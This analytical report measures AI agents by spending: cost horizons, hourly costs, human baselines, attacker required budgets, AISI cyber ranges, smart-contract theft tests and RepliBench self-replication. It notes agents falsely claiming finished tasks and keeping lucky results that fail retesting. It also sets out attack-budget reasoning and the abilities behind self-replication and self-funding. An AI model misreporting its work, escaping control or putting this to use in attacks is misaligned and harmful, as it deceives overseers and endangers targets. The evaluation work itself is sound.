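Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and had the longest expenditure horizon, at $3,300. GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster and had a horizon of $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero. Both had appeared to make progress during their runs, but the gains disappeared when METR timed their programs again. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest will often keep one that was fast only by chance. METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times.

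These horizons depend mostly on how much the agents eventually achieved and very little on how efficiently they did it. At METR's rate, people would charge $3,750 for a 1.5% speedup, so Opus 4.8's horizon couldn't have exceeded that amount even if its tokens and processors had been free. METR also expects a more economical scaffold to make little difference.

Some of the speedup was also of little use. The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes and would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change stopped training at the first check that reached the target by chance. Counting only the acceptable part would limit the horizons to about $2,250 for Opus 4.8 and $1,250 for GPT-5.5.

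The assumed cost of human work matters even more. METR recalculated both horizons with a lower and a higher cost.

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR says the order of the models is roughly preserved, but GPT-5.5 leads in the first row. People are so cheap in that row that they overtake both agents almost immediately, before the agents have found most of their improvements. The $14,400 figure is well above the $10,000 budget, so it presumably rests on the assumption that Opus would have found little more. With only one run per model, the gap between the two agents could also be luck.

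Newer models would probably do better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers a related contest to improve the optimizer, the part of the training program that updates the model's weights. Its best Claude Fable 5 run closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record, compared with 39.4% for Opus 4.8 and 8.1% for GPT-5.5. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* plots its results against time and tokens rather than dollars, so they don't give expenditure horizons.

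The expenditure horizon also covers only agents that work alone, though many researchers work with an agent. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a training script, with help from either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. The Fable group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus group reached in eight. At $150 an hour, this saves about $540 of labour per person, not counting any difference in token costs. But both groups had a model's help, so the pilot doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working alone.

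### Other measures from the same curves

In a companion note, METR lists other ways to summarise how results rise with spending. The table gives the main ones and the cases where each fails.

| Measure | What the evaluator reports | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | The result for $1,000, for example | Misleading if agents are still improving at that budget |
| Score at the plateau | The result once extra money adds little | Undefined if the curve never levels off |
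| Spending at a fixed score | The required budget | No finite value if the agent never reaches the score |
| Returns to spending | The gain from each doubling of the budget | No single value if the gain keeps changing |
| Expenditure-adjusted score | The result after allowing for its cost | Depends on how much money a point is worth |
| Human-equivalent spending | What people would need to match the agent's result | Undefined if people never reach that result |
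| Expenditure horizon | The largest budget at which the agent keeps up with people | No finite value if agents always win, and unstable if the curves are nearly parallel |
| Relative cost at a fixed score | People's cost divided by the agent's | Changes with the chosen score, unless one curve is a constant multiple of the other in cost |

The last measure can make the same agent look cheap or expensive, depending on the improvement chosen for the comparison. In the invented example, a 0.7% improvement costs $500 with the agent and $1,750 with people, so people cost 3.5 times as much. A 1.4% improvement costs $5,000 with the agent and $3,500 with people, so people cost 70% as much. An evaluator who reports only one of these ratios should explain why that level of improvement matters.

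Relative cost has the advantage that it still works once agents improve enough to beat people at every budget, when the expenditure horizon no longer exists.

Measuring the spending needed to reach a fixed score can miss gains in the highest score a model can reach. Suppose an old model and a new one both need $100 to reach a score of 50, but the new one can also reach 80, which the old one can't reach at any price. Measured by the spending needed to reach 50, the new model shows no improvement. METR notes that new models often extend what agents can achieve, as well as lowering the cost of what they could already do.

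METR's time horizon is related to human-equivalent spending but treats each result as a pass or a fail, so it ignores how far the result was above or below the pass mark. It also doesn't fully specify how much the agent may spend, which matters more as agents' costs approach those of people.

### Ord's hourly costs

If agents complete longer tasks only because their users pay for far more tokens, they could become able to do a week's work while costing more than the person they would replace. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility in December 2025, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*

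Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. The horizon is measured in the time a person would take, so a task that costs the agent $20 and takes a person two hours costs $10 an hour.

Ord used a chart that METR published with its GPT-5 results, showing how each model's time horizon grew with the amount it could spend per task. Ord marked a "sweet spot" on each curve, where the hourly cost is lowest, and a later "saturation point", where a 10% increase in cost lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

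| Worker | Point on the curve | Cost per human hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of its plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Tasks of about 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Two-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Its full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |
| Human software engineer | Best rate | $120 |

Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both points. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that unsustainable spending was driving part of METR's trend. Ord also warned that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated the OpenAI models' prices from those of the older o1. The true costs of o3 and GPT-5 could therefore be several times lower.

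### Longer tasks or a higher share of the human cost

Redwood Research suggests dividing the agent's cost by what a person would charge for the same task. If a person charges $120 an hour and a model does one-hour tasks for $4 each, the model costs about 3% of the human price. A successor that does four-hour tasks for $16 each also costs about 3%. If the successor needed $240 for a four-hour task instead, it would cost 50% of the human price, and another such increase would make it more expensive than a person.

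Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the cheaper kind. It thinks some advances, such as those behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably depended on much more computing relative to the human cost. Redwood's graphs use made-up data to illustrate the distinction, so they aren't evidence about which kind of progress occurred.

A 2026 analysis of METR's individual runs measured token cost as a share of human cost. For each model, it used successful runs on tasks about 0.8 to 1.3 times as long as the model's 50% horizon. The share was roughly 3% for the leading models and had not risen as horizons grew. When the analysis counted only successes that cost less than one thirty-second of the human cost, the horizon still doubled about every three months, nearly as fast as with no cost limit.

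This result differs from Ord's mainly because Ord used the most an agent could spend on any task, while the later analysis used what successful runs cost. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. On METR's chart, a time horizon of that length required a spending cap of over $10 per task.

The gap comes from how METR fits the horizon. Successes on long tasks pull the fitted curve upwards, so a model's two-hour horizon may depend partly on four-hour tasks it completed. Suppose successful two-hour tasks cost $2 and successful four-hour tasks cost $20. The four-hour successes count only if the cap is at least $20. With a $20 cap, Ord's method divides $20 by the two-hour horizon and gets $10 an hour, although the two-hour tasks cost $1 an hour. The later analysis estimates that this method overstated typical hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending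 on the model.

The 3% figure is closer to what a company would pay, because providers charge for the tokens used rather than for the cap. It is also based on more and newer models, which makes Ord's case that hourly costs are rising look fairly weak. Extra spending can still lengthen an agent's horizon, as it did when AISI raised the token cap, but that gain would be in addition to the trend.

The figure has weaknesses too. Only total token counts were available for most runs, so the analysis assumed that half the tokens were input and half were output. Agents may also succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of any given length. And because the main figure excludes failures, it is lower than the cost per success. If half the runs fail and a failed run costs as much as a successful one, each success costs about 6% of the human price. Including failures raised the relative cost for several reasoning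 models, but the cost generally stayed well below that of a human.

A person also has to check the agent's attempts for failures. If each attempt at a two-hour task takes 15 minutes to check and half of the attempts fail, every success needs 30 minutes of checking. This checking costs 25% as much as having a person do the task, and several times the token bill. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulated mixed teams of people and agents and similarly found that an agent's capability mattered more than its price per token. Better agents had higher token costs, but these were outweighed by the benefits of fewer bugs and less supervision.

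Large company bills are consistent with the 3% figure. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) quotes an Nvidia vice president who told Axios that their team's computing costs were "far beyond the costs of the employees". *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top researchers' bills for coding agents reach $23,000 a day. At 3% of the human price, that would buy work that would cost about $770,000 if people did it, or roughly 640 eight-hour days at $150 an hour. Nobody would have hired that many people for one researcher, so much of the money probably goes on work that people would otherwise never have done, or on runs that fail.

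### Which people, and at what price

All of these comparisons also depend on which people the evaluator chooses. In the NanoGPT contest, the top ten of 38 contributors produced 90% of the total speedup. An ordinary engineer on the same wage might take much longer to achieve each 1% of speedup, which would make the agents' horizons longer. The contractors whom METR timed for its time horizons had about five years' experience on average, according to *WeirdML Time Horizons*.

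The wage is also a choice. METR uses $150 an hour, or $300,000 a year, which it considers a reasonable salary for a junior AI researcher. Ord read a rate of $120 an hour from METR's earlier chart. A salary leaves out benefits, office space and recruitment. If these added 40%, a 1% speedup would cost $3,500 instead of $2,500, and the agents would have longer horizons without having improved. The speedrun is a volunteer project, so METR's figure estimates what the work would cost if people were paid for it.

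Training is harder to treat equally. One contributor spent about 70 hours on a first record, mostly learning the program and the submission process. At $150 an hour, that is $10,500. Evaluators don't charge an agent for its developer's training runs, so it seems fair to leave out a researcher's education too. But the tokens an agent uses to read an unfamiliar program count toward its cost, so the time a newcomer spends learning the same program should count as well. An employer who already has an experienced researcher can leave that time out.

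The evaluator should count the cost of the tools people use, including language models, as part of the cost of their work. *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out that METR's human testers could use language models on the RE-Bench tasks. The participants in PaperBench could use them too.

Counting failed human attempts can raise the cost per success substantially. Suppose three people try a task. Two succeed, after four and six hours, and the third gives up after eight. The successful attempts average five hours, which costs $600 at $120 an hour. But an employer who paid all three would pay for 18 hours to get two successes, or $1,080 each. An agent that does the task for $30 costs 5% of the $600 figure and 2.8% of the $1,080 figure.

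*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) explains that METR uses the average time of successful human attempts. Including failed attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If human costs were wrong by the same factor, the 3% share could be about 1% to 7%, still far below the cost of a person. The doubling rate hardly changed in any version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than the level of the horizons.

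Some human failures should arguably be left out. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports that METR has given little weight to its data on human reliability because participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. We learn little about how often a committed employee would fail from a contractor who gives up because the pay isn't worth it. METR's NanoGPT estimate includes the hours contributors spent on dead ends, but it leaves out people who tried to set a record and never did.

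### Two prices for a human game

ARC-AGI-3 shows that two reasonable-sounding estimates of human cost can be far apart. ARC Prize paid human testers $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. The testers attempted about nine games per session, so the base fee was about $12.78 per game.

ARC Prize also calculated the cost of the energy used by a tester's brain alone. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours in a 90-minute session. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, this costs 0.6 cents per session, or 0.067 cents per game. GPT-6 Astra's run at maximum effort in the provider scaffold cost about $315 per game. The middle row of the table assumes a tester who completes six of the nine games, and it includes the bonuses.

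| What counts as the human cost | Cost per game | Astra's cost as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Basic pay per game attempted | $12.78 | 25 |
| All pay per game completed | $24.17 | 13 |
| Electricity for the brain | $0.00067 | About 470,000 |

ARC Prize considers the brain's energy use a closer comparison with AI than a human player's fee, because most of the fee pays for the person's time and willingness to take part. But Astra's bill also covers more than energy, since OpenAI's prices have to help pay for processors, buildings and staff, much as a wage has to cover rent and food. Someone choosing between Astra and a human player should compare Astra's bill with the player's pay. Comparing energy use would require knowing how much electricity OpenAI's servers used during the games, which can't be worked out from token prices.

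## What resource-adjusted scores show about dangerous competence

An agent's cost relative to human pay is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. By ARC Prize's figures, GPT-6 Astra cost about 25 times a human tester's basic pay per game, and an employer could reasonably reject it for that reason. But someone planning a crime may be unable to find a skilled accomplice at any price, and might gladly pay 25 times the normal rate.

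An evaluator can read the results of the same agent in four ways, each of which bears on a different danger.

| Reading | What it measures | Danger it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Best result at a large budget | How far the agent gets when tokens and money are plentiful | What a rich actor could do |
| Required budget | The least spending that reaches a harmful outcome at a stated success rate | How many actors could do it |
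| Growth from a small stake | Whether the agent earns more than it spends, starting with little | Whether it could fund itself |
| Slope of the capability curve | The gain from each tenfold increase in spending | What further spending would buy |

An agent that needs $5 million to break into a bank's network is mainly dangerous in the hands of governments and large criminal groups. Millions of people could do harm with an agent that can run a convincing fraud for $5, even if it could never break into the bank. McFadyen and colleagues make a similar distinction between the two ends of a capability curve and note that few studies test a wide enough range of budgets to cover both.

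### How dividing by cost can hide danger

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the simulated network attacks that AISI was using in May 2026. The security company XBOW also tested it and called it "a major advance". But XBOW judged it "not best-in-class" after allowing for estimated running costs, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Giving an agent built on GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

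That is useful advice for a company buying security tests, but it could mislead someone assessing danger. No other model had completed the harder of AISI's two simulations, so an attacker who needed that ability had no cheaper substitute. A cost-adjusted average over many tasks gives little weight to a task that only one agent can do.

XBOW's finding still matters for tasks that both models can do. An attacker can choose the cheapest agent that works, so the relevant figure is the lowest required budget among the agents they could get. An expensive new model doesn't raise that figure.

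Efficiency scores can also leave out much of the progress between models. McFadyen and colleagues compared model generations by how many tasks they could solve in at least two runs, how many tokens they used on those tasks, and how reliably they solved them. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, but they used clearly fewer tokens on only four. On expert-level mathematics, they solved many more problems but did not use clearly fewer tokens per problem.

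### Calculating the required budget

Let P(b) be the best chance of success that an actor can get by spending up to b, however they divide the money between runs. The required budget for a success rate p is

R(p) = the smallest b for which P(b) ≥ p

Suppose a single run succeeds 5% of the time at $100 and 50% of the time at $10,000. The required budget for a 50% chance might seem to be $10,000. But if an attacker makes n independent attempts at $100 each, the chance that at least one succeeds is

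1 − 0.95ⁿ

A required budget means little without the success rate it is meant to achieve. If each attempt costs $100 and has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success passes 50% at the fourteenth attempt, so an attacker needs $1,400 for a better-than-even chance. An attacker with that budget who stops at the first success spends about $1,025 on average. A 90% chance takes 45 attempts, or $4,500.

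The calculation assumes that a failed attempt loses the attacker only the money spent on it. Suppose each failure also has a 10% chance of alerting the target, which then shuts the attacker out for good. Each attempt then has a 5% chance of success and a 9.5% chance of getting the attacker shut out. The chance of ever succeeding is 5 ÷ 14.5, or 34%, however many $100 attempts the attacker can afford. The budget needed for a 50% chance goes back up to $10,000, because only the long run succeeds half of the time on the first try.

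It also matters why the short run succeeds 5% of the time. If one target in 20 has a weakness that the agent always finds, repeating the attack on a single target doesn't improve the odds, but trying 14 different targets gives a 51% chance of breaking into at least one. The required budget is therefore much lower for a criminal who will take any victim than for someone who wants a particular company's files.

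Now suppose that token prices fall tenfold and the agent stays the same.

| Method | Chance of success | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short run | 5% | $100 | $10 |
| Fourteen short runs | 51% | $1,400 | $140 |
| One long run | 50% | $10,000 | $1,000 |

After prices fall, someone with $100 can buy ten attempts instead of one, which raises their chance of success from 5% to 40%. A required budget stated in dollars therefore goes out of date. A test that caps tokens would show no change, because the agent hasn't improved.

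### AISI's multi-step cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that an agent has to attack through a long chain of steps. AISI's corporate range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines. Its industrial range, Cooling Tower, has seven steps. In both, the agent starts with access to the network and faces no defenders.

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the corporate range rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and required no particular skill from the operator. A 59% gain would raise 9.8 steps to about 15.6. The almost sixfold improvement between models was a much larger proportional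 gain than the one from using ten times as many tokens.

Steps are an uneven measure of progress because some take much longer than others. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps covered only about 6 of the 14 hours (43%) that AISI estimated an expert would need for the whole attack. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

An average step count also doesn't show whether any run finished, which determines the harm in many attacks. Three months after the last of those seven models came out, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the corporate attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished the corporate attack in three of ten.

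An individual could afford a run of 100 million tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a run of that length cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A government could pay for more than 11,000 such runs with $1 million. The results at the top of AISI's curves are therefore good evidence of what an individual could afford to do, but much weaker evidence of what a state could do.

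The slope is hard to interpret without the level it starts from. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of five models were still improving on the corporate range at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it had reached the limit of its ability, and Mythos Preview probably because it was already completing most of the attack.

Extending a slope beyond the data is risky too. GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, reached step 7 of the corporate attack with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Someone who had seen only the first 11 steps would have expected the two to get about equally far. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

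### The Zero Energy range

AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. The costs and times below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
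|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Since every run succeeded, the median cost is also an estimate of the budget needed for a 50% success rate. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs finished for about $168 or less. The required budget therefore fell by about 60% from one model to the next, while the success rate stayed at 100%.

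Unlike in the invented case, many short attempts would probably not be cheaper than one long run here. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run cost about $50. If only that one run in 12 would have finished under a $50 cap, an attacker would need eight capped attempts, costing $400, for a 50% chance of success. The exact figure is uncertain because it depends on a single quick run.

GPT-5.6 Sol's required budget is unknown rather than infinite. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

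The $168 covers only the model's tokens. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking, and a setup error gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI intended. A real attacker would have to get a model without safeguards and might also have to gain that initial access, and either could cost far more than the tokens. The network had automatic security controls but no security team, so the result doesn't show how likely an attacker is to get caught.

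Somebody else's earlier attack can also be a starting resource. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one model exploited the progress a different model had already made on a target, which saved it time and money. Evaluators should therefore reset the target between runs, or the later runs will understate the cost of an attack from scratch. In real life, the first successful attack on a system may lower the budget needed for the next one.

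### How many actors could afford it

The research organisation RAND (2024) sorts cyberattackers into five categories by their resources and abilities, describing these categories as thresholds on a continuum rather than distinct groups. Money is only part of the definition, since the highest category covers operations comparable to about 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, plus the infrastructure and access a state has built up over decades.

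*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) matches the same five categories to five levels of security, so an AI developer can decide which attackers it wants to keep out and look up the protection it would need. Measurements of required budgets could help keep such a scheme up to date. If an agent can now carry out an attack for $168 that used to take a team of professionals, defences designed to stop only amateurs may no longer be enough.

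A low token bill doesn't put every attack within an amateur's reach, because an agent can replace skilled labour but not necessarily a well-placed insider or years of secret access to a supplier. Some thefts were feasible for amateurs long before agents. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered routes that rely on people, such as careless conversations, highly feasible for attackers in all five categories.

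The number of capable actors also depends on who can get the model. AISI estimates that the best downloadable models trail the leading closed ones by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, and nobody can withdraw it. Downloadable models can also be cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, the downloadable GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, while the closed Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

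But cheap tokens don't help if the agent never finishes the attack. A run of 100 million tokens with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost an estimated $1.19, though the model made less progress on the corporate range than the older Sonnet 4.5. Completing the full attack with V4-Pro could cost more than with a model whose tokens are 70 times as expensive, or no budget might be enough.

Company safety frameworks can describe a dangerous ability without mentioning money. OpenAI classes a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can do either of two things:

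- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

These criteria specify the target and the amount of human help, but not a budget. OpenAI has classified both of its GPT-6.2 models as Critical, and AISI says its Zero Energy results support that classification for GPT-6.2 Astra.

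Leaving the budget out of a threshold stops developers from arguing that an ability is harmless just because it is expensive today. But a model that meets the threshold for $10 million per attack then gets the same label as one that meets it for $100, even though the second probably calls for much tighter control over who can use it. Stating the lowest budget at which a model met the threshold would separate the two cases without changing the threshold.

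### A test that counts stolen money

Some security tests measure results in dollars. In a 2025 project for Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested agents on smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and move cryptocurrency automatically. Their benchmark contains 405 contracts that attackers robbed between 2020 and 2025. Each agent had 60 minutes to steal from a simulated copy, and the researchers converted what it stole into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft.

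On 34 contracts that attackers robbed after the models' training data ended, three models together succeeded on 19, for a total of $4.6 million. Two of those 19 account for 92% of the value, and the other 17 were worth about $22,000 each on average. How much an agent stole depended mainly on how much money the contract held, not on how complex the attack was, so growth in the amount stolen is a poor guide to how much the agents' skill improved. Over a year, the success rate on these newer contracts rose from 2% to 56% (28-fold), while the amount stolen rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million (920-fold).

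The dollar measure captures a difference between runs that the success rate counts as one success each. On one contract, GPT-5 stole $1.12 million, while Claude Opus 4.5 stole $3.5 million because it looked for other places with the same flaw.

Dividing by the starting money would make the same theft look trivial. Every agent started with a million units of the blockchain's own currency. Even if a unit were worth only $100, each agent would have started with $100 million, and stealing $3.5 million would be a return of 3.5%. The gain is the better measure of harm here. But because every agent started with the same large sum, these results don't show whether an attacker with $1,000 could have carried out the same theft.

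Xiao and colleagues call the $4.6 million a lower bound on the economic harm that such agents could enable. That seems too strong, since the researchers chose contracts they knew to be vulnerable, which real attackers had already robbed. They acknowledge that nobody can calculate a profit from this part of the study, because a real attacker would also have to pay to search all the contracts that turn out to be safe.

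A second test covered 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the same two flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's tokens cost $3,476, so its profit was $218, or 6%. The larger flaw was worth about $2,500, and without it GPT-5's search would have lost about $2,300.

Newer models should make such a search cheaper, but perhaps by less than the 70% fall the study found in median tokens per successful theft over four generations of Claude models. That figure covers only successful runs. At GPT-5's average of $1.22 per run, its two successful runs would account for less than $3 of the $3,476 bill. GPT-5 spent almost all of the money on contracts where it found nothing, so the bill depends on how quickly an agent can rule out a safe contract.

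### Whether an agent could fund itself

Despite the 6% profit, an agent that started small would probably run out of money before it could reinvest any earnings and grow. Suppose an agent has $100 and searches those contracts in random order at $1.22 each. It can afford 81 of the 2,849, so it has about a 6% chance of finding either flaw and a 94% chance of ending with nothing. Its expected takings are $105, slightly more than it spends, but it will very probably be ruined, like Kelly's gambler who bets everything.

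To have a 50% chance of finding at least one flaw, the agent would need to search about 835 contracts, so its required budget is roughly $1,020 in search costs. It might find only the smaller flaw, worth about $1,200, and it couldn't repeat this on the same contracts. To keep funding itself, an agent needs a continuing supply of new opportunities as well as a profit on the first one.

It also has to be able to receive and spend the money. AISI's *RepliBench* tests this as part of assessing whether an agent could copy itself across the internet without human help. AISI identified four abilities the agent would need: obtaining its own weights, installing copies on other computers, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping control of the computers it uses. It then built 20 groups of tasks to test these abilities separately, in sealed environments with simulated services where possible.

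In the results AISI published in 2025, agents were good at renting computers through ordinary websites and handling cryptocurrency payments. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. None passed a simulated bank-style identity check, so without a person's help they would have been kept out of most of the traditional financial system. *RepliBench* concludes that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. Those results are now old, and AISI expected newer image generators to help agents with the identity check.

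The best model had a better than 50% chance of at least one success in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups. That is a generous standard, because an agent that succeeds on 7% of tries would meet it. An agent that can do each part may also still fail at the whole task. If it has a 50% chance at each of four stages, it will get through all four in a single attempt about 6% of the time. AISI claims only that an agent that can't do all the parts probably can't replicate, not that an agent that can do them all will succeed.

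An agent may fail a test it could pass. Some models noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue, or skipped the parts that seemed unethical. Others claimed to have finished without doing anything. A low score can therefore reflect unwillingness, which someone might remove by modifying a copy of the model.

### What each kind of measure misses

The three traditions behind these measures cover different parts of the problem.

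| Kind of measure | What it shows about danger | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, such as action counts | How few tries the agent needs in a new situation | The cost of its thinking, and the harm from each try |
| Economic, such as profit and growth | Whether the agent can gain resources and keep them | Harm that earns nothing, and gains from breaking the law |
| Capability, such as success at each budget | What the agent can do, and for how much | Detection, access to the model, and whether the agent is willing |

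Using these measures together can fill some of their gaps. For example, AISI's earlier ranges had no penalty for setting off alarms, so an agent that made thousands of clumsy attempts could score the same as one that made a few careful ones. Counting actions would distinguish the two agents, and the careful one would worry a defender more because it gives less warning. None of these measures accounts for an agent that takes resources outside its allowance. Doing so is dangerous in itself, and it also makes the agent seem to need a smaller budget than it does.

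Critics often object that simulated profit is a poor measure of real-world power. They are largely right about the dollar amounts in business simulations such as Vending-Bench and CEO-Bench. An agent that turns $1 million into $12 million in CEO-Bench has shown that it can plan over hundreds of steps and act on incomplete information, but nobody should expect it to earn $11 million in a real business.

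The objection is weaker where the simulation copies something real. Four days after the agents in the smart-contract study found the smaller of the two new flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000, close to what the agents had estimated it was worth.

Tests on real software support both sides. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers FrontierCyber, a benchmark that uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used software, which shows real ability. But it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the highest category, although it had beaten AISI's hardest range in every completed run.

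Simulations can also overstate an agent's abilities by leaving out defenders and legal consequences, or understate them by using small budgets and a simple scaffold. AISI says that its Zero Energy results are "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable for what the models can do in that environment, but it doesn't follow that they would succeed at least as often against a company with a security team, and AISI doesn't claim this. Running a range with active defenders at several budgets would give a required budget that accounts for the risk of getting caught.
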